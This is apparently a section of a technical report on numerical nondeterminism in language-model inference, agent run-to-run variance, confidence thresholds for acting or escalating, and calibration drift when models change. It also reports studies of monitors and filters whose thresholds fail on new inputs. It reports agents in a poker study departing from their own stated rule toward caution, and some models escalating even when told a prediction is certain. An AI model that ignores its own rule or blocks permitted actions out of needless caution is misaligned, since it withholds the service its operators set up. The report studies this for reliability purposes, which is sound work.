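Most choices have wider margins than this. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy support agent, "look up the order" scores 1.15 higher than the next option. Du and colleagues estimate that, in one small model, switching between BF16 and FP16 typically shifts the difference between two scores by about 0.037, too little to reverse a lead of 1.15.

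Once a token changes, it becomes part of the input to every later step, so the scores of all the following tokens change as well. Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model 1,000 times to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, which makes decoding greedy, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses shared their first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City", both of which are correct. Since the most common text appeared only 78 times, most of the variety must have come from later near-ties among the 992.

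### How often outputs diverge

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect of hardware and batch size by running four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on maths and programming tests, using greedy decoding. Each model answered every question in 12 settings, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, writes out long reasoning before it answers. Its outputs diverged on over 90% of the 500 maths problems in MATH500 when it ran in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

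Its accuracy on MATH500 varied little across the 12 settings in BF16, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. On the harder AIME 2024 competition problems, the standard deviation was 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32. That test has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is almost three answers. Output length also varied, with an average standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens per problem. The two models that don't write long reasoning varied by less than two points in accuracy. Long reasoning contains more token choices, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens in it often had nearly equal probabilities.

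Du and colleagues kept the hardware and batch size fixed and changed only the number format. They ran TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, in BF16 and in FP16 on 100 prompts from each of three tests. The outputs diverged on 59% of the maths prompts and on 64% and 70% of the prompts in the two coding tests. When both runs used FP32 throughout, none diverged. Converting the stored 16-bit weights to FP32 before running the model still left 11% to 12% of prompts divergent, because the two formats had already rounded the weights differently. Within each format, repeated runs were identical, so a developer who tested only one format would have concluded that the system was deterministic.

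The gap between the top two scores explained which prompts diverged. It averaged 0.039 where outputs diverged and 5.733 where they agreed. Of the 59 maths prompts that diverged, 30 did so at an exact tie in BF16. The size of the rounding error inside the model didn't explain the divergence, and was slightly larger, on average, for the prompts that agreed. As with the refund threshold, the number of cases near the boundary mattered more than the average error.

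Chodavarapu and Xu (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalence*, studied the key-value cache, which stores a model's intermediate results for earlier tokens so that they aren't recomputed at each step. Running with and without the cache is mathematically equivalent, but the additions happen in a different order. In a controlled test of three models on 600 maths problems each, the flip rate was between 1.0% and 1.2% in FP16 and exactly zero in FP32. A larger experiment in the paper found different outputs in all 31,500 pairs of runs, usually from the first generated token. That is hard to reconcile with a flip rate near 1%, so the controlled test is better evidence, since something besides rounding may have differed between the two setups in the larger experiment.

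Different text often produces the same result. Du and colleagues compared the programs that another model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote in BF16 and FP16. Only 26.2% matched token for token, but 97.6% had the same outcome when run. The same model was much less stable on maths, where 19 of 100 answers changed between right and wrong. Nine were right only in BF16 and ten only in FP16, so the changes nearly cancelled out in the overall scores, which were 27% and 28%. Llama-3.2-3B solved 66% of the problems, and only 2% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

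Digits were over-represented by a factor of eight among the tokens that flipped. This matters for an agent that writes refund amounts and order numbers, where changing a digit is rarely harmless.

### Making output repeatable

The simplest remedy is to calculate in FP32, but Yuan and colleagues report that this doubles both memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to FP32 just before use. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32 and keeps divergence below 3.4%.

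When the top two scores are within 0.001 of each other, Du and colleagues use FP32 to recalculate the model's final layer, which produces the scores. This happens at about 1% of steps and adds less than 4% to the running time. It raised the share of identical maths outputs from 41% to 63%. Recalculating at every step gave only 60%, and including an earlier part of the model lowered the share to 44%. The extra calculations changed scores at steps where the two runs would otherwise have agreed, which created new differences. The method also stopped helping once the batch reached eight requests.

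Batch-invariant inference adds each request's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab implemented it by rewriting the relevant kernels (GPU programs that each perform one operation). With these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate test, the time to serve 1,000 requests rose from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used serving program, built on this work.

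Later systems are mostly designed to reduce the slowdown from making output repeatable. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request for repeatable output can force the whole batch onto slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in its test. Its system generates text at full speed, checks it, and rolls back when the check fails. *CoRun* (2026) and *BlockLock* (2026) keep the standard kernels as far as possible and make the batch shape repeatable. *BlockLock* always generates with 256 slots, which wastes computation when there are few requests.

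Xin and colleagues found that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results vary because software picks between kernels according to the batch. Their system fixes those choices in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes built into two popular serving programs. At least on the configurations they tested, slowdown is no longer a strong objection to repeatable output.

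New kernels can reintroduce the problem. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) confirmed that 19 of 83 released kernels written by AI agents violated batch invariance. An automatic check during development raised the share of kernels that passed from 67.6% to 91.9%.

All these methods make a near-tie give the same result each time, but they don't widen the gap between the two scores. If "approve" scores 20.07 and "refuse" scores 20.05, the refund agent would write "approve" on every run of the same claim. A customer who worded the claim slightly differently could still get "refuse".

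### Ten runs of the same agent

An agent's run contains many more tokens than a single answer, and tool results add to the input during the run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured the resulting variation between repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs and feature requests with automated tests. The study tested three models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on every task, for a total of 60,000 runs.

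For each combination, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The spread remained at temperature 0, where Qwen3-32B, for example, solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the tasks with one of the scaffolds. Bjarnason and colleagues mention both numerical differences and the tools' environment as possible causes, but their experiment doesn't separate the two. Whatever the cause, by their calculation, reliably detecting an improvement of two points takes about nine runs of each agent, and an improvement of one point takes 36.

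Runs diverged early. For DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding, the median position of the first difference was token 5 at the usual temperature and token 56 at temperature 0, both a tiny fraction of a complete run.

One pair of runs shows how such a difference can change the outcome. The task was to let programmers loop directly over the pages of a "Paginator" object in Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens of reasoning. At token 94, the first run began to plan a search for the Paginator class, while the second began to plan a check of the Django source code. The first run's opening tool call searched a single file, and the second run's searched a whole directory. The first run then inserted the new code in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. The second run read more of the surrounding code,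 found the right place and passed.

The example shows a path from a token to an outcome, but it doesn't prove that token 94 determined the result. Both runs included thousands of later choices, some of which may also have been near-ties. To measure the token's effect, someone would have to restart the agent many times from each version of token 94 and compare the success rates.

### Measuring the spread

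Two measures describe how much an agent's success varies between runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent has solved a task in c of m runs, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A task solved in five of ten runs has a pass@3 of 0.917 and a pass^3 of 0.083. The score for a benchmark is the average over its tasks.

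The table sets two of Bjarnason and colleagues' results beside two imaginary agents that also solve 34.4% of tasks on average.

| Agent | pass^5 | pass@1 | pass@5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE-preview | 15.5% | 34.4% | 52.9% |
| Devstral-2 | 49.1% | 63.5% | 76.2% |
| Imaginary: solves the same tasks every time | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Imaginary: has a 34.4% chance on every task | 0.5% | 34.4% | 87.9% |

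DeepSWE-preview lies between the two extremes. It solves some tasks reliably and others almost never, but its results on a large group of tasks vary from run to run. Retrying helped most in the study for Devstral-2 with the other scaffold at temperature 0, where pass@5 was 24.9 points higher than pass@1.

The relevant measure depends on how the agent is used. A programmer with a good test suite can run an agent five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@5 is relevant. The refund agent decides each claim once, and the shop wants it to be right every time, which is closer to what pass^k measures.

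### Where tool calls differ

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) compared tool calls instead of tokens. Six models each attempted 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times at temperature 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so every difference between runs came from the model.

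The models were fairly consistent about which tools they called and in what order. Pairs of runs had an average similarity of 0.87, where 1 means identical sequences. The arguments they passed to the tools, such as search terms and dates, were less consistent, at 0.69. With ambiguous requests like "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", similarity fell to 0.79 for the sequence and 0.52 for the arguments. This fits the near-tie explanation, because a vague request leaves several reasonable first steps with similar scores.

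When two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. The runs were short, which makes this figure less striking. Even tasks classed as hard averaged only three tool calls, so the first two steps made up much of the run.

Yagubyan also found that 90.2% of runs were correct where the similarity of tool sequences was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% elsewhere. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which marked a run wrong if it skipped a required tool. Consistency of tool arguments did not predict success, and Yagubyan concludes that variation in them is benign. That may be true of search terms and date formats, but an agent that can issue refunds also passes the amount as an argument. In Hydari and Iqbal's database example, a few extra tokens in a query fetched a different set of customers.

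### Agreement and correctness

If runs diverge early, comparing their first few steps may be an easy way to detect trouble, and Yagubyan recommends monitoring the first two tool calls. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tested how well early agreement predicts a correct answer. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times at temperature 0.7, for a total of 8,000 runs. The questions required combining facts from several documents, and the models used tools to search, retrieve a document and finish.

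Mehta scores the predictions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct case ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Agreement at step 2 scored between 0.49 and 0.60, depending on the model, so it was nearly useless for predicting correctness. Two runs can search for different things and find the same fact, or make the same first search and both misread the result. Monitoring the first two calls can show that a run has departed from a reference, but not whether the departure is a mistake.

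Agreement over complete runs was more informative. Measures such as the spread of final answers had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. When a model's ten runs on a question followed at most two different sequences of actions, the model was right 82% to 87% of the time, compared with 41% to 65% when the runs followed four or more. Much of this gap reflects difficulty, since hard questions produce both more varied runs and more errors. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the association was weaker for three models and disappeared for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

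Making an agent more repeatable also doesn't reliably make it more accurate. In a smaller test with 20 questions, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 reduced the average number of action sequences that Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed from 1.7 to 1, but its accuracy stayed at 85%. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older model, rose nine points at temperature 0. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, DeepSWE-preview did worse at temperature 0 with one scaffold, falling from 31.4% to 20.4% of software tasks.

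Some errors recur from run to run. On 5.5% to 10% of Mehta's questions, depending on the model, the runs followed at most two sequences and the most common answer was marked wrong. On the hardest questions, about 30% of these cases were correct answers worded differently from the answer key, and the rest were real mistakes. Consistent errors made up 61% of all errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four models, and 25% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent. Rerunning a more consistent agent was therefore less useful for learning about its mistakes.

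## How agents apply thresholds to their own estimates

An agent that writes down an estimate and then acts on it can choose wrongly for three reasons. Suppose the refund agent should refuse any claim with a fraud probability of 0.10 or more. If the evidence supports 0.40 and the agent writes 0.03, it has made a bad estimate. If it correctly writes 0.40 but approves the claim because the customer sounds sincere, it has misapplied its own rule, which can happen however far the estimate is from the threshold. If the evidence supports 0.09 and it writes 0.11, the claim is so close to the threshold that a small error changes the decision.

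### Bad estimates and misapplied rules in poker

To tell these errors apart, an observer has to know what the estimate should have been, which is rarely possible for a refund claim but is possible in poker. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, put a language model in every seat of a simulated Texas Hold'em game, where each decision depended on two numbers. Equity is the player's chance of winning the hand, which a program estimated from 500 simulated deals. Pot odds are the number of chips needed to call, divided by the size of the pot after the call. If a player must add 10 chips to a pot of 50, the pot odds are 10 ÷ 60, or 0.167. A player with exactly that equity breaks even by calling, so the pot odds are the indifference point between calling and folding.

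Before each move, the agents wrote their equity, the pot odds, the rule and their decision on four labelled lines. The rule was to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. Claude Haiku 4.5 played 150 hands and made 1,928 usable decisions, of which 62.1% matched the reference action for the calculated equity. Wang could diagnose 653 of the 731 that didn't match. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, played 200 hands in a separate run.

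| Source of the wrong choice | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated equity off by more than 0.15 | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Misapplied rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Case close to a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |
| Wrong choices diagnosed | 653 | 466 |

In one logged decision, Haiku put its equity at 0.42 and the pot odds at 0.167. It correctly restated the rule, which meant raising with any equity above 0.217, but then called because it considered the hand's strength "marginal". Its estimate was 0.203 above the threshold, so this wasn't a close case. The other misapplications were similar, with an average distance of 0.19 from the threshold. The flip-rate formula for a single threshold doesn't cover these errors, because they don't depend on how many cases lie near the threshold.

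Of Haiku's 218 misapplications, 99.5% were risk-averse, meaning the agent called, checked or folded when the rule required a raise. Raising is the most aggressive action available, so any departure from a required raise is cautious by definition, and this rule often requires one. This weakens Wang's argument that an agent that simply couldn't compare two numbers would err in both directions.

A second experiment gives better evidence that hedging was part of the cause. Wang told the agents in half the seats to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. These agents misapplied the rule in 6.8% of decisions and matched the reference action in 68.8%, compared with 13.9% and 60.6% for the agents without the instruction. Wang also told them that they must raise when above the threshold, even with a weak-looking hand, so the instruction targeted the bias directly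 as well as requiring consistency.

DeepSeek misapplied the rule in only 3.1% of its usable decisions, against 11.3% for Haiku. Its errors came mostly from its equity estimates, and about four-fifths of the large estimation errors were too low. DeepSeek therefore also leaned towards caution, but because of its estimates rather than how it applied the rule. Only 62% of its responses were usable because it often stopped before writing all the required lines. Wang considers the gap between the models too large for the missing responses to explain.

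The reference rule is a simplification. Nobody can calculate perfect play for a game with several players, and a strong player might well call with the 0.42 hand. Each misapplication is still a contradiction between the agent's own numbers and its rule, whether or not that rule is good poker. But the shares in the table depend on the reference rule, since they cover only decisions that departed from it.

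Stating a rule in the prompt didn't ensure that the agents followed it. In the main experiment, which didn't require the four lines, Haiku matched the reference in 54.6% of decisions when its prompt contained the rule and in 53.1% with a minimal prompt. It matched 61.0% with a prompt that omitted the rule but included an instruction to think step by step. Adding the rule didn't reliably help any of the three models tested.

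The agents nearly always carried out the decision they had announced. When Haiku wrote its decision on a labelled line, its action contradicted that decision 0.7% of the time. A cruder program, which searched the agent's reasoning for phrases such as "should raise", put the figure at 26.4%, but it often picked up an option that the agent had mentioned and rejected.

### When to act and when to escalate

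An agent's decision to act or escalate also combines an estimate with a rule. Let p be the probability that the agent's answer is right, and R the cost of a wrong action divided by the cost of an escalation. Measured in escalations, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × R, so a calibrated agent should act when

p > 1 − 1/R.

If a wrong action costs four times as much as an escalation, the threshold is 0.75. For the refund agent, R is $90 ÷ $5, or 18, so the threshold for approving a claim without review is 0.944. This is equivalent to the earlier limit of 0.056 on the fraud probability.

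An agent that acts too often may be overconfident, or it may judge its accuracy correctly and use a low threshold for acting. Its escalation rate alone can't distinguish the two. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) separated them by telling the model how accurate a prediction was likely to be. Their main tests used records of real decisions about hotel bookings, loans, toxic comments and film preferences. A typical prompt described a loan applicant and stated that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

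For each model, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to the escalation rate at each level of stated accuracy. The model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. They then removed the stated accuracy and measured how often the model escalated without it. If it escalated 30% of the time, for example, they took its estimate of its own accuracy to be the stated accuracy at which it had also escalated 30% of the time.

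The table gives the implicit thresholds for all eight models. The last column gives the cost ratio at which each threshold would be correct, calculated by applying the formula in reverse.

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost ratio R it would suit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
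| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

A threshold above 100% means that the fitted line never falls to 50%, so the model would usually escalate even if the prompt said the prediction was certain to be right. The prompts didn't say how bad a mistake was compared with an escalation, so none of the thresholds was wrong. They are the models' defaults, and they differ greatly even between models from the same company. On these figures, a shop that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini and kept the same prompt would go from an agent that treats a mistake as 11 times as bad as an escalation to one that treats it as about twice as bad. The thresholds are approximate because a straight line is a poor fit for several models, whose escalation rates didn't fall steadily as the stated accuracy rose.

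Most models also overestimated their own accuracy. The estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. The models' average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual averages were between 75% and 80%. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low for one group of loan applications and 27 points too high for one group of comments. The experiment doesn't test the assumption behind these self-estimates, that a model reacts to its own doubts as it does to a statistic in the prompt.

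The models' confidence in their own accuracy was largely unrelated to their tendency to escalate. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy but was one of the two models most inclined to escalate. A developer who measured only calibration would therefore learn little about how often a model escalates.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to a threshold of 75%, the correct one for a cost ratio of 4. They counted a choice as correct if the model escalated when the stated accuracy was below the threshold and acted when it was above.

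| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No costs, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen barely responded to the costs unless it could also reason about them. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but made it escalate less, so its choices were no better overall. The runs with more reasoning used 50 scenarios per condition and the others used 250, so the scores from the runs with more reasoning are less precise.

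Training worked better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that started from the accuracy given in the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the cost ratio, and compared the result with 1. The trained model then chose correctly in at least 98.3% of cases on every dataset, including the film preferences, which it hadn't seen in training. But it had learned the rule, not how to estimate accuracy. When the prompt gave no statistic, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and applied the rule to it without arithmetic errors. These figures were generally too high. At a cost ratio of 4 they were close to the threshold, and only 48% to 68% of the model's choices were correct. At extreme cost ratios, the same estimation errors rarely led to a wrong choice.

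### Tuning a threshold on past cases

Developers often set a threshold from data instead of costs. They choose an error rate they can tolerate, then use cases with known answers to find the lowest confidence threshold that keeps errors among the accepted answers within that rate. The agent escalates everything below the threshold. The error rate on new cases can still exceed the chosen rate, even if the new cases are of exactly the same kind.

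Nandakishore (2026), in *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, tested this with Laya Typed-Decisions, a small open model that answers fixed-format questions about invoices, customer service, security alerts and the records of AI agents. The target was an error rate of at most 10% among accepted answers. On 1,000 decisions, a threshold of 0.70 gave 9.2%. On another 1,000 decisions from the same source it gave 14.0%. (An "error" here is a disagreement with labels from a larger language model, which can itself be wrong.)

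The threshold did worse on the second set because the procedure had used the first set twice. It corrected the model's confidence with isotonic regression, which fits a flexible rising curve to the data, and then chose the threshold on the same decisions. The curve had fitted that set's noise as well as its general pattern, so many of the set's own errors fell below the threshold. The second set wasn't harder. When Nandakishore accepted the same share of both sets, ranked by the model's original confidence, the error rate was 14.3% on the first and 12.7% on the second. A simpler correction with a single adjustable number gave error rates of 9.4% on the first set and 10.0% on the second, at a threshold of 0.75.

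Allowing for sampling error would also have helped. If the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the error rate had to meet the target, the procedure would have set the threshold at 0.80. The error rate on the second set would then have been 10.1%, with 53% of decisions accepted instead of 67%. Nandakishore worked out these explanations after seeing the results, but a retrained copy of the model showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with an error rate of 8.7% on the data used for fitting and 10.3% on new cases.

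The threshold of 0.70 also made sense only with the correction to the model's confidence. The published model was underconfident, with an average confidence of 55% and an accuracy of 77%. Before the correction, 18.8% of decisions met the threshold, and 99.5% of those were right. After the correction, 67.2% met it, and 86.0% of those were right.

### When the system chooses which answers to check

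A threshold can fail on familiar cases if the system changes which answers reach it. The models in *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) answer directly when their confidence is at least 0.90 and otherwise reason at length. The paper tested thresholds meant to keep errors among accepted answers to 5%. For the 4-billion-parameter model, on a set of difficult decisions in Chinese, 27.9% of the accepted answers reached by reasoning at length were wrong. Their error rate exceeded the target in all 20 random splits of the data.

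An overall error rate can hide this because it is a weighted average. Suppose that 96% of accepted answers are direct, with an error rate of 4%, and the remaining 4% of accepted answers come from the reasoning route, with an error rate of 27.9%. The overall error rate is 0.96 × 4% + 0.04 × 27.9%, or just under 5%, so the system meets its target even though more than a quarter of its answers are wrong in the cases that were hardest for it.

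When Zhuang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each route, the system accepted no answers from the reasoning route. That met the target, but the extra reasoning prevented no escalations. On a different test set, the same model's reasoned answers were safer than its direct ones. With a 5% target, it could accept only 2% of its answers overall, but 23% if it accepted only reasoned ones. A developer therefore can't assume that one route always needs the stricter threshold.

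Choosing the highest-scoring of several answers causes a similar problem. A model with 9 billion parameters scored answers to reasoning problems, and of those it rated between 80% and 90% likely to be right, 92% were right. When the system generated 32 answers to each problem and kept the one with the highest score, only 78% of the chosen answers in that range were right, because the highest of 32 scores is often an overestimate. With 16 answers per problem and a 5% target, thresholds tuned on individual answers exceeded the target in 44 of 67 combinations of models, while thresholds tuned on the selected answers exceeded it in none.

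### New kinds of cases

When the cases change, a detector's ranking often stays more reliable than its threshold. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a detector that looks for signs of compliance in a language model's internal activity. The paper set a threshold in each of 20 subject areas to give a 5% false-alarm rate, then applied it in each of the others. The detector still ranked cases fairly well, with an AUROC of at least 0.79 for every pair of areas. The median false-alarm rate was 7%, but in the worst twentieth of pairs it was about 26% to 31% or higher.

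A threshold that raises no false alarms during tuning can still raise them on new inputs. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a filter that compares an agent's replies with known text raised no alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two models. On harmless replies to new request templates that used new source formats, it flagged 7.8% of the first model's replies and 35.9% of the second's. The strict threshold also reduced the number of real problems the filter caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to one.

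Some thresholds keep the error rate steady even when a model has less evidence. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cut the number of video frames that a model saw from 18 to 6. With a confidence threshold of about 0.71, the error rate among accepted answers stayed almost the same, at 9.4% and 9.3%, while the share of questions answered fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The model was less confident when it saw fewer frames, so more of its answers fell below the threshold. At a lower threshold of 0.625, though, 17.9% of the accepted answers were wrong even with all 18 frames.

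*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of a confidence threshold across different tasks. JEV is a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible verdict and writes no text. It judged which of two answers was better, or whether an answer matched the evidence. If its confidence was below a threshold, GPT-6 Astra, a much more expensive model, judged the case instead.

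JEV's confidence predicted its errors well on most of these tasks. On the 3,744 items where its confidence was at least 0.90, JEV scored 94.7% and GPT-6 94.4%. On the other 1,106, JEV scored 67.7% and GPT-6 75.0%. Li and colleagues fixed a threshold of 0.90 in advance and applied it to 1,610 new pairs of answers. The system escalated 31% of the pairs, including 85% of those that JEV got wrong. It scored 93.4% at 41% of the cost of GPT-6 alone, which scored 92.5%. The system could beat the stronger model because JEV and GPT-6 made different mistakes.

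However, the best threshold varied widely by task. To stay within half a point of GPT-6, the system needed no escalation on ordinary comparisons of replies, a threshold of 0.80 for checking answers against evidence, and 0.99 for difficult reasoning, maths and code. At 0.99 it escalated 90% of cases. The threshold also depended on which model received the escalated cases. When that was GPT-5.6 Sol, the same selection rule gave 0.70, which helped slightly on the ordinary comparisons but lowered the score on the difficult ones by 4.8 points. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold were difficult, so the easy ones largely determined the result.

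Li and colleagues also estimated how much data it takes to choose a safe threshold. They looked for the cheapest threshold that lost no more than two points of accuracy compared with GPT-6. When they chose it by the measured loss, it exceeded that limit on new data in 40% to 50% of simulated trials. When they required a pessimistic estimate of the loss to meet the limit, about 100 labelled examples reduced the failures to about 5%, and separate thresholds for easy and difficult tasks reduced them to under 1%. On two new and difficult sets of tasks, the pessimistic rule gave thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The system matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2% exactly, but it escalated 74% of cases and saved only a quarter of the cost.

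A confidence threshold can't filter out errors if confidence doesn't track them. When JEV judged whether long replies contained false statements, without a reference text, it was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 91%. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.498 for detecting errors, which is no better than chance. It was also confidently wrong more often when the worse answer was the more elaborately written one. Li and colleagues tested only one version of JEV on finished answers, and didn't test it inside an agent, where its verdict would determine the next step.

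### When the model behind a threshold changes

Replacing the model that produces an estimate can make a threshold invalid even if the cases stay the same. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google warned that a threshold set by hand may stop being valid when the model is retrained on new data. Someone chose the threshold to suit the old model's scores, and nothing in the software records that dependence.

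A better model can cause the same trouble as a worse one. Suppose the shop upgrades the refund agent's model. The new model ranks every claim in the same order as the old one, so it does equally well on any test of ranking, but its estimates are twice as high for claims with a low risk of fraud. At the shop's threshold of 0.10, the agent now refuses every claim with a true probability of 0.05 or more. With a density of 1, it refuses an extra 500 of every 10,000 claims, about 460 of them from honest customers, for an expected loss of about $1,250. As with the robot arm, raising the threshold (here to 0.20) would fix this, but only after someone notices that the estimates have changed.

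Measured differences between models are larger than this. *When to Assist and What to Suggest* (2026) compared six candidate models for a gate that decides when to offer a user a hint. The threshold that kept false alarms to 2% varied more than threefold among them. In the worst case, running one model at another's threshold lowered its F1 by 28 points. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases they catch. The models' headline scores didn't predict the size or direction of the change. The model that ranked cases best was also the worst calibrated, so a developer who switched to it and kept the old threshold could easily have made the system worse.

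The form of a question can also change the same model's estimate. Li and colleagues put 48 judgments to JEV both as a choice between two labels and as a yes-or-no question. Its probabilities for the same answer differed by 0.055 on average between the two forms, and one close decision changed. An engineer who rewrites a question in a seemingly equivalent form should therefore check the threshold again.

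Choosing a new threshold repairs only some of these changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) examines what happens when a language model that grades other models' work is replaced by a new version. If the new version grades everything higher or lower but keeps the same order, a developer can correct its scores using anchor items, which both versions have graded. On one Qwen model, this correction raised F1 from 0.777 to 0.833. If the new version ranks the items differently, the developer has to grade everything again or keep the old version. The scores can also collapse, so that good and bad work receive nearly the same grade.

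The paper's check for collapsed scores uses its own threshold of 0.30. One Mistral model's scores had collapsed, but its result was close to 0.30. When the researchers repeated the check on random resamples of the anchor items, it flagged the model only 51% of the time. They recommend a larger test whenever a result is near the threshold.

Average accuracy can hide such changes. *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (2026) measures them more directly when a full network is replaced with a smaller one made by removing connections. It applies the old threshold to both models and compares, case by case, whether each would accept its answer or send it for review. This comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a shop could run it on last month's refund claims before switching models.

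A system also needs a default for cases where nobody has fitted a threshold. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives a procedure for correcting Laya's confidence. The software it describes keeps separate thresholds for different types of question and numbers of options. If a question belongs to a group without a threshold, the software does not accept the answer, however high the model's confidence is.

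## Switching and feedback in control theory

The calculations so far treat each decision as separate. During a run, however, an agent's action changes what it observes next, creating a feedback loop in which an error can affect the next input. Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system by repeatedly measuring it and acting on it, and control theorists have studied thresholds in such loops for decades. A flip in a loop may correct itself a moment later, or it may cause more flips.

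### One threshold or two

Suppose a heater warms a room by 0.2 degrees a minute, and the room cools by 0.1 degrees a minute when the heater is off. A thermostat checks the temperature once a second and uses a single threshold of 20 degrees to turn the heater on and off. When the temperature falls just below 20, the heater comes on, and one second of heating lifts the temperature past the threshold, so the heater goes off. Two seconds later the room has cooled by the same amount and the heater comes on again. The heater therefore starts about 20 times a minute. Engineers call this rapid switching chattering.

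Now suppose the heater turns on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5. The room takes five minutes to warm through that band and ten to cool back, so the heater starts four times an hour. Using one threshold to switch and another to switch back is called hysteresis. IEEE's *Bang-bang Control* describes the width of the band as a trade-off between chattering and accuracy. Here the temperature strays half a degree from the target instead of a few thousandths.

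Inside the band, whether the heater is on depends on which threshold the temperature crossed last, so at 20.0 degrees it may be on or off.

### Rounding inside a loop

A thermostat controls a room that would drift slowly without it. The effect of coarse decisions is clearer in a system that runs away from its target. Let x be the distance from the target, and suppose it doubles at every step unless a controller intervenes:

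next x = 2x + control.

With an exact measurement, a control of −2x brings x to zero in one step. Suppose instead that the controller receives x rounded to the nearest multiple of D, so that the possible values of x fall into cells of width D. It applies −2 times the rounded value, which gives

next x = 2 × (x − rounded x).

The new state is twice the rounding error. Since that error is at most D/2, x is within D of zero after one step, wherever it started. But x doesn't generally settle at zero. When x is less than D/2 from zero, the rounded value is zero, so the controller does nothing and x doubles at each step until it leaves the cell.

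The table follows two runs whose starting points differ by 0.001, with D equal to 1.

| Step | First run | Second run | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.008 |
| 6 | −0.800 | −0.736 | 0.064 |
| 7 | 0.400 | 0.528 | 0.128 |
| 8 | 0.800 | −0.944 | 1.744 |
| 10 | −0.800 | 0.224 | 1.024 |

The controller takes the same first seven actions in both runs, and the gap between the states doubles at each step. At step 7 the boundary at 0.5 lies between the two states, so the controller leaves the first alone and pushes the second down by 2, which widens the gap to 1.744. An error of 0.001 would flip a single decision in roughly one case in 1,000, but in this loop it is certain to flip an action within ten doublings, because by then the gap is wider than a cell.

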